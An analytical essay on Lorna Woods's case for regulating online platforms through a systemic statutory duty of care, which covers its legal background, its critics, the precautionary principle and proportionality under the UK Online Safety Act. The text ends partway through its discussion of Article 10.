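# Lorna Woods's case for regulating platform systems and design, not individual content

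## Background: content rules, the duty of care and Woods's writings

Lorna Woods, an internet law scholar at the University of Essex, argues that the law should hold online platforms responsible for how they design and run their services, rather than police individual posts. She developed the argument from 2018 with William Perrin, a former government adviser who played a leading part in creating Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Maeve Walsh joined them later that year, and the charity Carnegie UK Trust published most of the work. Their central proposal was a statutory duty of care, enforced by a regulator, that would require platforms to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The proposal became the starting point for the UK's Online Safety Act 2023.

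Woods contrasts two kinds of law. Content-by-content rules attach duties or liability to particular items, for example through an order to remove one illegal post. Systemic regulation applies to how a company designs, runs and resources its service, and the test is the service's overall risk of harm.

### The law before the proposal

Media and telecoms law has long distinguished those who create or choose content from those who only carry it. A newspaper is responsible for the articles it chooses, but a telephone company, which connects callers without knowing what they say, is not responsible for their conversations. Woods (2021), in *Introducing the Systems Approach and the Statutory Duty of Care*, traces this distinction between publisher and intermediary into the early internet era, when legislators in Europe and the United States wanted to remove obstacles for a young industry. Both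 protected intermediaries from liability for their users' material, though to different extents.

The European rules are in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which the UK implemented and whose basic distinction it kept after Brexit. The Directive does not define an intermediary. Articles 12 to 14 give a form of intermediary immunity, meaning legal protection from liability for users' content, to each of three activities: acting as a "mere conduit" that transmits data unaltered, caching (making temporary copies so that data travels faster) and hosting (storing other people's material). Woods and Perrin (2019) say in *Online harm reduction* that social media companies most likely count as hosts, if they can claim immunity at all.

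A host keeps its immunity while its role is technical, automatic and passive and it does not know of the illegal material. Once it knows, it must remove the material "expeditiously" or lose its protection. This led to notice and takedown, in which someone reports a post and the company reviews it, then either removes it or risks being held liable in court. The Directive does not specify a procedure, and practice varied. Some member states held that a host had actual knowledge only after a formal notice from the authorities, while others let judges decide when it did. The EU's Court of Justice added that a host counts as aware if the facts it knew would have led a "diligent economic operator" to identify the illegality.

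Article 15 also bans general monitoring. A member state may not order a host to watch everything its users post, although it may require monitoring in a specific case. The ban protects privacy and free speech. However, Recital 48, in the Directive's explanatory preamble, allows states to place duties of care on hosts to detect and prevent certain kinds of illegal activity. Woods and Perrin concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between these specific duties and general monitoring.

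Woods and Perrin did find room for regulation within the Directive's hosting immunity. The immunity covers liability "for the information stored", and it gives no defence against an injunction. A rule about the content of a post therefore conflicts with the immunity, but a rule about how the platform functions, such as how quickly its systems must process complaints, need not. Woods and Perrin also raised a problem with their own scheme. A host can lose protection by learning too much or by ceasing to be passive, so a company that looked for harmful material might expose itself to more liability than one that did not. They answered that not every safety measure would have that effect, and that the European Commission had already suggested reading the Directive so that proactive steps against hate speech would not count against a host.

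The European Court of Human Rights worked from similar assumptions. In *Delfi v Estonia* it found no breach of free expression when national courts held a professional website liable for a user's defamatory comments, partly because the site had to some extent encouraged them. It did find breaches in later cases involving less extreme language. Woods discusses these rulings in *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, a paper she wrote alone for Carnegie UK Trust in December 2019. She observes that they all place the point of control after someone has posted.

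Social media did not fit this distinction well. A platform does not commission its users' posts as a newspaper commissions articles, but it does rank, recommend and target them, which a telephone company never did with calls. Politicians mostly reacted by asking which of the two a platform was. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, framed the problem this way in its 2017 report on the intimidation of parliamentary candidates. Some wanted to remove platforms' immunity entirely. Woods and Perrin thought this was the wrong starting point and looked for a model outside media law.

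### Woods and the texts

Woods began as a solicitor in a technology, media and telecoms practice in the City of London. Her publications listed on the University of Essex's *Prof Lorna Woods* page go back to the mid-1990s and include a book on European broadcasting law, a standard textbook on EU law, articles on surveillance and data retention, and a 2015 piece on *Delfi*. She also contributed to studies of self-regulation and co-regulation, in which an industry writes some or all of its own rules. By 2018 she had spent two decades working on sectors where regulators supervise companies, and the proposal reflects that experience. She received an OBE in 2020 for services to internet safety policy and is now an emeritus professor.

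Woods and Perrin began working together on online abuse in 2016, when they supported Anna Turley MP's Malicious Communications (Social Media) Bill, a private member's bill prompted by the effect of abuse on women in public life. According to *Tackling online harms*, the University of Essex's celebratory account of its own professor's achievement, the duty of care started as notes on the back of a sandwich packet. In January 2018 the pair offered Carnegie UK Trust a series of unpaid blog posts, which began to appear in February. They refined them in April in evidence to a House of Lords committee.

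The scheme changed considerably over the following year. As Woods summarised it in an October 2018 post, it applied only to services with a large audience, somewhere above a million users. Woods and Perrin (2019) dropped this threshold in their January paper, *Internet Harm Reduction*, because people they consulted had pointed out that children can come to terrible harm on small networks. They also extended the scheme to messaging services that allow large or public groups. The April 2019 report, *Online harm reduction*, brought the work together in one document just before the government published its plans for legislation in the Online Harms White Paper.

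Woods and Perrin welcomed the White Paper as a "powerful, systems-based proposal" in Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019). In a fuller but less enthusiastic response that June, *The Online Harms White Paper*, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019) called it a significant step and said nobody could expect it to be perfect. In December, in *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, a short post introducing her longer paper, Woods (2019) complained that the government's plans relied too heavily on notice and takedown, with separate codes for separate kinds of content. According to her university profile, the White Paper adopted the proposal. That is fair for the duty of care and the regulator, but Woods plainly doubted that the systemic part had survived.

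The same month, Woods, Perrin and Walsh published their own bill, Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*. They wanted to prove that a short law could work, and kept it to 20 sections by amending the Communications Act 2003, which already gave Ofcom most of its powers. Two book chapters followed in 2021. Woods wrote *Introducing the Systems Approach* alone for the German publisher Nomos, and *Obliging Platforms to Accept a Duty of Care* with Perrin for Oxford University Press.

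The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. Woods has since worked on its implementation as principal adviser to the Online Safety Act Network, led by Walsh. The Network coordinates civil society's dealings with Ofcom and Parliament. In *The Online Safety Act*, Walsh (2026) puts the Network's membership at more than 80 organisations and individuals. Woods wrote *Safety by Design*, an explainer for the Network on the Act's stated aim that services should be safe by design.

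Three texts give Woods's position in her own words: the December 2019 paper on fundamental freedoms, the Nomos chapter and the safety by design explainer. She wrote the 2018 proposal, both 2019 reports and the Oxford chapter jointly with Perrin, and the draft bill with Perrin and Walsh. The Nomos chapter is presented as an account of the Carnegie work, so the two groups of texts differ more in authorship than in doctrine. Authorship does matter when it comes to the Act, because none of the three wrote it.

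### A duty of care without a lawsuit

The phrase "duty of care" comes from the tort of negligence, the branch of judge-made law that compensates people for injuries caused by carelessness. A claimant has to show four things:

- the defendant owed them a duty to avoid this kind of injury;
- the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of reasonable care;
- that failure caused the damage;
- the damage was not too remote or unforeseeable.

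The law of negligence offers very little to someone hounded by strangers on a social network. English courts are reluctant to compensate mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and they rarely hold one party liable for what others did. The claimant would also have to show that the company's carelessness caused their own injury.

Parliament has often written duties of care into statute where the common law fell short. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, for example, requires those who control premises to keep visitors reasonably safe. Woods and Perrin took their main model from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers almost every employer in the country. Section 2(1) requires an employer to protect the health, safety and welfare of employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under that standard, an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time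 or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Section 3 extends protection to other people whom the business may affect.

The 1974 Act mentions some matters, such as safe machinery and staff training, but mostly leaves employers to assess their own risks and choose their own measures. The Health and Safety Executive, a public regulator, supervises the results. It can serve improvement or prohibition notices and, as a last resort, prosecute. The regime gives someone injured at work no claim, so they have to sue in negligence. Woods finds the Act useful as a model because it separates a dangerous environment from the injuries that happen in it. In her analogy, a platform's systems correspond to the environment and individual posts to the injuries.

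The statutory duty uses the vocabulary of negligence but applies a different test. A negligence court decides whether a defendant should pay for one past injury. The regulator instead asks whether the company took sufficient care in general, so no one has to prove what caused a particular person's harm. Woods adds that negligence case law would not bind the regulator, and that the presence of harmful material on a service would not by itself amount to a breach. American readers in particular tend to associate "duty of care" with lawsuits, and Stanford CIS (2020), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford, published a post cautioning them that the systemic version creates no liability for any particular piece of content.

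The April 2019 report offers draft wording for a duty of care in two parts. An operator must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its users are "free from harm arising from its operation or use". It must also conduct its business so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, people who do not use the service but may be affected by it are not "appreciably harmed". The duty to non-users is deliberately weaker, following the 1974 Act, which protects third parties less fully than employees. The 2018 version had covered only users. Woods and Perrin added non-users with cases such as revenge pornography in mind, where a woman whose intimate pictures appear on a site suffers no less if she has never joined it.

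The December 2019 bill repeats both limbs almost word for word and specifies what an operator must do. The operator must carry out "suitable and sufficient" risk assessments, keep them under review, take technical and organisational measures to reduce the risks, and do any necessary testing. The bill also lists harms the duty covers, including terrorism, the stirring up of hatred, fraud, threats to the democratic process, and damage to the well-being of children and vulnerable people. Ofcom would enforce these requirements but could not require general monitoring, so the protection in Article 15 would continue.

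Under the April scheme, the regulator could demand information, issue enforcement notices and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global annual turnover, whichever was higher. It could also make a company display its offence on the screen its users see most. It would not deal with individual posts. Woods's October 2018 summary had made an exception where the regulator reasonably suspected that a defective company system was behind an item, but the later report states the principle without that exception.

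Individuals would get no new right to sue and no right to take a personal complaint to the regulator. They would keep their existing rights, such as suing for defamation or going to the police. Woods and Perrin gave several reasons for these limits. Claimants might add allegations of systemic failure to ordinary claims, so that a company faced the same accusation twice. Health and safety law had already attracted complaints about a "compensation culture". Legal aid was generally unavailable, so very few people could afford to sue a large platform, and a right to do so would have been worth little to most of those harmed.

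That relies heavily on one regulator, which might be slow or miss something. Their safeguard was the super-complaint, which would let designated bodies, such as advocacy groups, formally raise a systemic problem. Under the draft bill, Ofcom would have 90 days to publish a response saying what it proposed to do, if anything, and why.

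## Why regulate the system: the argument and its objections

### What counts as the system

Woods uses "system" to cover the code that ranks and delivers posts, the terms of service, the business model, and the staff and money a company puts into enforcing its own rules. A platform that bans harassment but employs almost nobody to read complaints has a defective system in this sense, even if its code is good.

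Her December 2019 paper for Carnegie UK Trust describes four stages in the life of a post, and the company's choices matter at each. When someone writes a post, visible counts of likes and shares reward whatever attracts them. During dissemination, a recommender, the software that selects what each user sees, largely determines how far the post travels, and autoplay starts the next video unasked. Readers then engage with the post through the buttons the company provides for forwarding, muting or blocking. The last stage, deletion, includes moderation, complaints and court orders, and is the one on which the older law concentrated.

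In *Addressing the “infodemic” through a focus on online system design*, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2020) added advertising to the list. They asked, for example, whether it is risky to let advertisers target new parents with disproved claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism. They also wanted rules on how much companies spend on complaints and enforcement, perhaps with a percentage of revenue as the benchmark.

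### The argument

The case for regulating all this, instead of the posts, rests on four premises:

1. What happens on a platform follows from choices the company made.
2. Those choices are not neutral, because they influence how people behave.
3. Whoever makes the choices should answer for their foreseeable risks and bear the cost.
4. Rules about individual posts fail at scale, miss context and take effect only after the harm.

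Woods concludes that the law should make platforms responsible for their systems and keep takedown as a last resort. She accepts that some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, must be removed.

Woods and Perrin's first premise is that "everything that happens" on a service results from corporate decisions. Taken literally, this is false, because a man who sends a death threat has also made a decision. But the argument requires only the weaker claim that the company set the conditions in which he sent the threat and the victim received it, and could have set different ones. Some companies' own changes support this claim. In her December 2019 paper, Woods cites a report in *Wired* that US views of misinformation on YouTube fell by half after the company changed its algorithm to favour scientific claims with some evidence behind them. WhatsApp limited how often people could forward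 a message and claimed a 70% fall in "highly forwarded" messages, although Woods and colleagues complained that outsiders had no way to check the figure. Neither figure measures harm, but both suggest that a company can greatly change what circulates on its service without dealing with posts one at a time.

To support the second premise, Woods and Perrin draw on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in the 1990s that computer code works online much as architecture does in a building, by permitting some actions, making others easier and ruling some out. They combine this with the idea of a nudge, a design that steers people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They explicitly reject determinism, so a user who posts abuse remains responsible for it. Designers need not intend the effects of their designs. A team told to maximise time spent on an app, for example, may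 never consider its other effects on people. Woods and Perrin quote Sean Parker, a co-founder of Facebook, who said in 2017 that the people building these applications had asked how to consume as much of users' time and attention as possible. Although his remark is good evidence of the designers' aims, it is much weaker evidence of how their designs affected people.

The third premise combines a moral claim with an economic one. The moral claim is that people should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable risks of their choices. The economic claim concerns externalities, which are costs that one party's activity imposes on others, as when a factory pollutes a river that other people use. *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care* (Perrin and Woods, 2018) described the harm from social media as an "implicit subsidy". Society pays for the harm, so the company has little reason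 to prevent it. Under the "polluter pays" principle, the law returns the cost to the company, which then has a reason to invest in safety. The Online Safety Act Network has since made the same economic case to the Australian government.

Woods and Perrin doubted that customers could discipline the companies by leaving, because people cannot weigh what they give up to use a service if they do not know they are giving it up. They cited research by the think tank Doteveryone in which 62% of people did not realise that social media companies make money from data.

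The comparison with pollution has a weak point, which the internet lawyer Graham Smith identified early. In *Take care with that social media duty of care* (2018), he objected that Woods and Perrin assume the platform produces the harm, when its users do. He likened this to treating the sparks from a locomotive and the conversation of its passengers as the same kind of thing. He also pointed out that the "polluter pays" principle doesn't establish which effects of speech count as pollution. His railway comparison works well for a service that only carries messages, but less well for a recommender, which chooses what to show people by predicting what will keep them engaged. The economic argument is therefore strongest for companies that rank, reward and recommend content, and weakest for those that only host it.

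Woods (2019) gave her shortest defence of the fourth premise in *International Co-operation on Platform Governance*, addressed to a committee of parliamentarians from eleven countries meeting in Dublin. She told them that platforms carry an almost unimaginable amount of material, in many languages, with meanings that may be specific to one group. The posts change constantly, but the mechanisms that spread them stay much the same from one country to another. Notice and takedown also acts late, because it starts only with a complaint. Woods and Perrin thought it wrong to rely on victims to configure complicated tools and then persist with complaints that companies ignore.

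The points about scale and timing are hard to dispute. Context is a bigger problem for Woods's argument than she allows. A company that wants its recommender to stop promoting posts about self-harm still has to identify those posts, and a survivor's account of recovery may use the same words as a post encouraging self-harm. A company working at the level of the system can sample posts and tolerate some mistakes, but somebody still has to interpret the posts.

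### Three hard cases

In May 2021 the UK government published a draft Online Safety Bill whose duties mostly depended on defined kinds of content. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2021), in *The Draft Online Safety Bill*, welcomed its systemic approach but wanted a general safety duty to unify it. One part of their response, published by Carnegie UK Trust under the heading "Is the regime systemic?", gave three examples of harm that testing each post individually could miss.

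In the first example, a platform repeatedly sends someone lawful posts about self-harm. One such post may do too little damage to reach the threshold at which the company must act, but fifty in a week may do a lot. Deleting a post or two would not help, because the damage comes from the series, which was assembled by the company's recommender rather than by any user. This example supports Woods's argument best because the harm follows so directly from the company's choice.

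The Yorkshire Tea affair is less clear. A Twitter user criticised the brand after its teabags appeared in a photograph with the politician Rishi Sunak. Many people retweeted Yorkshire Tea's reply and tagged the critic, temporarily swamping that person's account. No single tweet had to be abusive for this to happen, so there was nothing obvious to take down. A design change might have helped, such as a limit on how many strangers can tag one person in an hour, whatever they say. But Twitter bears less responsibility here than in the self-harm case, because retweeting and tagging are ordinary tools that thousands of people use every day to hold a minister or a company to account. A limit that protects private people from a crowd would also shield ministers from this kind of criticism.

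Carnegie argued that the structure of TattleLife, a gossip forum, directs criticism at named individuals, so that comments unlikely to meet the legal threshold on their own can add up to a serious problem for the person they concern. The site's design clearly contributes, but it is hard to separate from the site's purpose, and a regulator who demanded a different structure would come close to objecting to what its users talk about.

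Together, the examples make a convincing case against judging harm only post by post. Not all of them support the stronger claim that the company caused the harm, which depends on how much the company did beyond providing a place to talk.

### The platform as a public place

Perrin and Woods suggested in May 2018 that the law should see a social network as a public place, "like an office, bar, or theme park", rather than as a publisher or an intermediary. Woods (2018) presented the analogy to a legal readership the following month in *A duty of care could regulate social media*. She used it again in the International Institute of Communications' *Platforms Are Public Spaces, So Let’s Treat Them Like One* (2019), adding that each space has its own risks and expectations of behaviour.

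The analogy explains why the duty can be general and why standards can vary. Nobody could write a rule for everything that happens in a pub or a park, so the law gives the occupier a broad duty. People accept rowdier behaviour in a late-night bar than in a family theme park, and Woods and Perrin would likewise allow rougher manners on a football fans' site than on a general service open to children.

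Smith, a London solicitor and the main author of the textbook *Internet Law and Regulation*, thinks the comparison fails for speech. He wrote in 2018 that the duties of occupiers concern personal injury and damage to property. They cover what people do on the premises, but not what they say. A theme park, for example, must keep its rides safe but has no duty to check what visitors say to each other.

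He went through cases in which one visitor had hurt another. In *Everett v Comojo*, a guest at a members' club stabbed two others. The Court of Appeal held that the club owed its guests a duty of care but had not breached it, because there had been no sign that the man was about to turn violent. In *Cunningham v Reading Football Club*, visiting fans broke lumps of concrete off dilapidated terraces and threw them, injuring a policeman. The club lost because it knew the crowd was very likely to include violent fans, and people had thrown concrete from the same terraces less than four months earlier.

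Both cases concern bodily injury. In *Rhodes v OPO*, by contrast, the alleged injury came from words, and the Supreme Court allowed a man to publish a blunt memoir of the abuse he had suffered as a boy, despite the claim that reading it would cause his own child psychiatric harm. Smith took the case as a warning against carrying ideas of injury and safety over to speech. In *A Ten Point Rule of Law Test for a Social Media Duty of Care*, Smith (2019) predicted that such a duty would almost certainly go well beyond any comparable duty offline.

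Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, raises a related objection in *Perrin and Woods Duty of Care*. It credits the proposal with moving past the sterile argument over whether platforms are publishers. But it observes that people seldom dispute that a physical injury is a harm, or defend a right to inflict one. People do dispute whether speech is harmful and defend their right to it, and a platform has to be fair to both the person who complains and the person who posted.

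Woods and Perrin agree with Smith that the common law is narrow, but they see this as the reason to legislate. They argued that civil law had fallen behind criminal law, which over the previous decade had begun to recognise emotional harm in offences such as stalking, harassment and coercive control. They did not want to cover everyday annoyance, and offered one judge's phrase, "grievous non-physical reaction", as a possible threshold. Smith had already answered that this assumes the conclusion, because the dispute is about whether a duty of care suits harms caused by words. In Smith's view, the claim that platforms produce different harms from bars also relies on a difference between the two, which an analogy cannot support.

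Smith is right that occupiers' liability provides no precedent for a duty to prevent distress caused by other people's opinions. His own example of the football ground, however, weakens another part of his case. Reading Football Club was liable for what its visitors did because its neglected terraces supplied the missiles they threw and it had ample warning. Woods alleges very nearly the same of a platform that knows its tagging tools fuel pile-ons. The law does, then, sometimes hold the owner of a place liable for what visitors do to each other, and the remaining dispute is about the kind of harm. Smith accepts that grooming, harassment and intimidation can cross from saying into doing, and the analogy is reasonably good for those. It gives very little support for a duty covering disinformation or views that merely upset people, so there Woods has to rely on her argument about choice and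 responsibility.

Smith (2023), in *The Pocket Online Safety Bill*, also objected to treating any platform for public speech, however basic, as inherently risky. If risky design is the problem, he argued, the law should not cover platforms that do nothing to create the risk. Woods and Perrin expected a regulator to class many internet forums as low risk and leave them largely alone. That would limit the burden but does not answer Smith's objection in principle. TattleLife provides a better answer because it shows that a forum can do harm through its structure, though it does not show that every forum does.

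### Judging the system without judging content

Woods and Perrin say their scheme is "content neutral" because it targets no type of speech. Yet in their 2019 report they also ask Parliament to give the regulator a list of harms, and several of these are types of speech, including racial and religious threats, hatred of women, disinformation, and disturbing material that children might see. Others, such as fraud and grooming, are conduct, but a company would often have to read messages to find them.

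The difficulty grows when the regulator starts to measure harm. Woods and Perrin borrowed their method from pollution control. The regulator draws up a template, and each company uses it to count the "artefacts" on its service that are likely to cause harm. The company publishes a plan, carries it out and counts again. If the total has risen or stayed level, the regulator may decide that the company is failing in its duty. "Artefact" is deliberately broad and covers types of content as well as features such as the recommender. Woods and Perrin would use samples, so no one would have to monitor every post. But people or software must still sort the sampled posts into harmful and harmless, following the regulator's code.

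Smith (2021), in *The Draft Online Safety Bill*, pressed this point by sorting safety duties by their effect on speech. Some do not affect content, such as a duty to provide a button for reporting abuse. Others are content-agnostic, meaning they slow or limit all posts alike, as WhatsApp's cap on forwarding does. The rest are content-related and single out particular kinds of material. YouTube's change to its algorithm was content-related because it had to distinguish claims with evidence from claims without it.

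He then applied the distinction to Carnegie's self-harm example. If repeated delivery is the danger, the company should restrict repetition of everything, including gardening videos. If it should restrict only the repetition of self-harm posts, the duty depends on a category of content after all. Smith saw "no escape from this dichotomy". He also noticed that, in the same document of evidence on the draft Bill, Carnegie both criticised the government for relying on categories of content and asked how the law would deal with huge volumes of lawful misogyny, racism and antisemitism.

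Woods had given her best reply two years earlier, in the statement she prepared for Dublin. "Problem content", she wrote, indicates a problem in the process, but the test of success is the care a company takes in designing, developing and maintaining its service. Carnegie's 2021 response similarly calls types of content "proxies" for types of risk. By her workplace analogy, an inspector who finds that one factory has ten times as many hand injuries as its neighbours will look for an unguarded machine, and any offence lies in how the employer ran the factory.

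This reply succeeds as an account of liability. It explains why a careful company would not be in breach because of one vile post, and why a careless one could not defend itself by deleting the one post a newspaper had found. It also fits many of the measures Woods favours, because companies can hide like counts, cap forwarding or hire more people to answer complaints without classifying any post.

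It does not resolve Smith's dilemma. A limit on repetition strict enough to protect a suicidal teenager would probably be stricter than anyone wants for gardening, so in practice a company will treat self-harm differently, and someone must decide what belongs in that category. The factory parallel also fails here, since inspectors rarely argue over what counts as an injury. Smith compares the user's post to a nail and the company to a hammer in the regulator's hand. The regulator may never punish a company for a single mistake, but that does little for the user whose post is wrongly restricted. The government's own figures for the draft Bill partly support him, since it expected extra content moderation to be the largest compliance cost for business, at £1.7 billion over ten years. Those figures are for the government's scheme, not Woods's, but hers would also need moderators.

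"Content neutral" is therefore too strong. Woods is more accurate in her December 2019 paper, where she admits that the duty is "inevitably" connected to content and claims only that most design changes are neutral between points of view. The duty still depends on categories of content, and how much speech is lost as a result varies with what a company does once it has sorted the posts. In the same paper, she describes how Pinterest worked with mental health specialists on a feature that offers information and coping techniques to people who search for subjects such as self-harm, without changing their search results. The feature requires Pinterest to recognise the subject, as does its ban on posts that encourage suicide or self-injury, but only the ban removes posts.

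## Precaution and proportionality: when to act and how far

### Acting before the science is settled

A regulator overseeing a platform's design must decide how much evidence of harm it needs before it intervenes. Woods and Perrin answered with the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act on good reason to believe in harm before science has settled its cause or extent. They took their version from the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), a UK government body that published it in 2002, after the public health controversies of the 1990s. Two conditions must hold, on the best scientific advice available in the time for a decision:

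- there is good reason to believe that harm may occur to human, animal or plant health, or to the environment;
- scientists are too uncertain about the consequences, or how likely they are, for anyone to assess the risk with confidence.

Woods and Perrin thought social media met both conditions, largely because it changes so fast and outsiders see so little of it. Companies often update their software more than once a day, and users notice few of the changes. A long randomised trial would need a company's close co-operation, and the service might be quite different by the end.

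Under the precautionary principle, ILGRA wanted potentially harmful businesses to carry on "at risk", with safeguards, though people often take the principle as a reason to ban whatever might be dangerous. Woods and Perrin recommended it to social media companies as protection against politicians who might ban certain content or speakers in a moral panic. A ban on social media for under-16s is closer to the prohibition they hoped to avoid.

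The precautionary principle directly guides only the regulator, when it decides which harms to include in its code. Companies must take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and case law on employers suggests that they would not be in breach for failing to guard against an unknown danger. But once the regulator has listed a suspected harm, a company can hardly call it unforeseeable, so the principle affects companies indirectly.

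### The evidence in 2019 and since

In 2019 Woods and Perrin relied partly on the UK Chief Medical Officers' *UK CMO commentary on screen time and social media map of reviews*, which accompanied a University College London survey of published research. The four officers, the UK's most senior government doctors, found no evident causal link between screen use and any particular harm to young people. They noted that this did not rule out an effect, and thought it "still wise to take a precautionary approach". According to the Department of Health (Northern Ireland), they considered the research insufficient to support guidelines on screen time but enough to justify action by schools, government and technology companies. They also called for a duty of care.

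Researchers still have not settled whether social media harms adolescents' mental health. *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), a review by fourteen scholars for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that adolescents who spent more time on social media reported poorer mental health. The correlation was small but consistent. It could mean that social media harms mental health, that unhappy teenagers use it more, or that something else, such as family circumstances, affects both. Only one of the seven reviews the scholars examined was high quality, and they found no experiment that had cut healthy adolescents' time on social media to see whether their mental health improved. Amy Orben, who directed the project, is now helping to lead a trial of reduced use in Bradford, according to the interests she declared to the Science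 Media Centre (2026).

Experts draw very different conclusions from this research. *Social media fuelling teen mental health crisis, report warns* (The Independent, 2026) reports that New York University academics found "overwhelming evidence" of direct harms such as cyberbullying and "compelling evidence" of indirect ones such as depression. They published their work in the World Happiness Report (2026), which also records that the US National Academies of Sciences found no support for causal conclusions about the whole population. *Global action needed to protect young people from digital media perils* (Newton, 2026) covered a *Lancet* series that included an analysis of reviews covering nine million people under 25. A month later, *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) still described only a weak link.

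Much of this research measures time spent online, but Woods's argument concerns design. The DSIT scholars complained that such studies routinely ignore what young people do and see there. They suggested that regulators might require companies to collect and share data on mood or well-being from the product experiments they already run, which would directly address the opacity that troubled Woods and Perrin. They also distinguished average effects across the population from severe harm to individuals, such as sexual exploitation. Acting against grooming does not require the precautionary principle, because its harm is not in doubt. The principle matters for suspected effects such as depression from heavy use, where the evidence is weakest.

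Weak evidence alone does not satisfy ILGRA's test. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2020), which checks the evidence behind UK government proposals, expects a department to show that it probably cannot assess the risk before it is too late to intervene effectively. The department should also try to reduce the uncertainty before acting, and review its decision as evidence arrives. Woods and Perrin's point about fast-changing, closed services partly meets this standard. The Bradford trial suggests that researchers can still reduce some of the uncertainty, so a precautionary rule made now ought to have a review date.

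The precautionary principle also covers less than Woods and Perrin needed. They wrote that there was "good reason to believe that harmful effects may occur to human[s]", but ILGRA's text refers to human *health*. That wording covers anxiety and self-harm but not fraud or damage to democracy, which are also on their list of harms, so the case for regulating those two has to rest on ordinary evidence. Even for health, the principle does not specify what a regulator should do. The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what precautionary action should look like.

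Precaution is more contentious when the suspected hazard is speech. In *Systemic Duties of Care and Intermediary Liability*, a May 2020 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Daphne Keller objected that the UK's White Paper blurred the line between illegal and harmful content. She argued that "harmful" content can include expression that human rights law protects and that lawmakers have no authority to restrict. She does not discuss the precautionary principle, but her objection points to a tension between it and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The principle allows the State to act before harm is proven, while Article 10 requires the State to justify any restriction, under a test that courts apply strictly.

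Woods and Perrin reply that precaution should lead to safer design and that the regulator, bound by the Human Rights Act, must not be a censor. This is a good answer for a cap on forwarding, which leaves every post up, but a poor one if companies respond to a suspected harm by removing lawful posts, because people's speech would then be restricted on suspicion alone.

### What a company would have to spend

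Once the regulator has identified a harm, proportionality determines how much a company must do about it. The limit is the 1974 Act's "reasonably practicable" standard, under which a company can decline a measure only if the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The table gives an invented example, in which a platform considers three measures to protect children from predatory adults.

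| Measure | Yearly cost | Value of the extra harm prevented | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block messages from unknown adults | £100,000 | £500,000 | Yes |
| Hire staff to review suspicious accounts | £600,000 | £300,000 | Probably |
| Interview every new user in person | £50 million | £100,000 | No |

The second measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs twice what it saves. Under this standard the company would probably have to adopt it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The third costs 500 times its benefit, so the company could refuse it. The 1974 Act sets no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and a real regulator would struggle to put a monetary value on a child's fear.

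In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"), the Health and Safety Executive says a company must take every reasonably practicable measure and may not choose a less protective one because it is much cheaper. The duty continues over time, since new technology can make a higher standard practicable.

Woods and Perrin dropped their threshold of a million UK users partly because of the danger to children on small networks. They had also noticed that mistakes in design and staffing while a company was growing had caused substantial problems later. And they pointed to other laws that make no exception for size, such as food hygiene rules, which even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow.

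Critics said that a duty on all companies would discourage new ones and entrench existing large ones. Woods and Perrin replied that a good regulator asks less of a small firm. A start-up could concentrate on obvious, serious risks, while a large company would have to deal with a wider range. The regulator would publish guidance in plain language, and libraries of "good code" could supply ready-made solutions to common problems. The regulator would be unlikely to punish a start-up severely, at least at first, unless the company refused to engage or behaved recklessly.

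This would limit the cost of compliance but not the uncertainty. In a follow-up post for Stanford CIS (2020), Keller argued that small companies can rarely afford to litigate over what a flexible duty requires. Large platforms would set the precedents, and small ones might remove too much content to be safe, which could make them less attractive to users. Clear guidance would help. Woods and Perrin argue mainly from practice in other industries and offer little evidence about what happens to new platforms.

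### The harm reduction cycle

To check whether companies were doing enough, the regulator would use the method borrowed from pollution control, a repeating cycle with six steps:

1. The regulator drafts a template for measuring the scope, quantity and impact of harm, and consults the public and the companies on it.
2. Each company adapts the template to its service, takes the measurements and publishes the results as a baseline.
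3. The company publishes an action plan. It separates what the company can do immediately from what will take longer, such as new code, and forecasts the effect on each harm.
4. Users, victims and campaign groups comment on the plan. The company need not accept every suggestion, but the regulator considers how it responded.
5. The regulator states whether it thinks the plan is sufficient, and the company carries it out.
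6. After enough time for the changes to work, the company measures again.

If harm has fallen by the second measurement, the company writes a new plan that builds on what worked. If not, it must plan again and may eventually face enforcement action. The measurements may also reveal new harms. Woods and Perrin expected well-run services to settle quickly at a much lower level of harm. They wanted shorter consultations than UK regulators usually hold, because the industry changes quickly.

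The cycle helps a precautionary scheme because it produces some of the evidence that was missing at the start. But the numbers can be misleading. A company that makes abuse easier to report may find more of it, and one that doubles its users may record more harm even if each user is safer. Deleting posts may also reduce a count faster than redesigning the service, so a regulator that looked only at totals could encourage the focus on individual content that Woods wants to replace.

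### Testing limits on speech

The "reasonably practicable" calculation weighs a company's costs against the harm prevented. It does not count the loss to a user whose lawful post disappears. Woods considers that loss in her December 2019 paper for Carnegie UK Trust, which applies the three-stage test of Article 10. Any interference with expression must:

1. have a basis in law;
2. pursue an aim that the Convention recognises, such as preventing crime or protecting the rights of others;
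3. be necessary in a democratic society, which means that it meets a "pressing social need" and is proportionate.

States have more latitude to regulate commercial speech than political speech, and more when they have to balance competing rights. Woods gives weight to the Article 8 right to private life, which includes psychological integrity. Neither this right nor freedom of expression automatically takes priority over the other.

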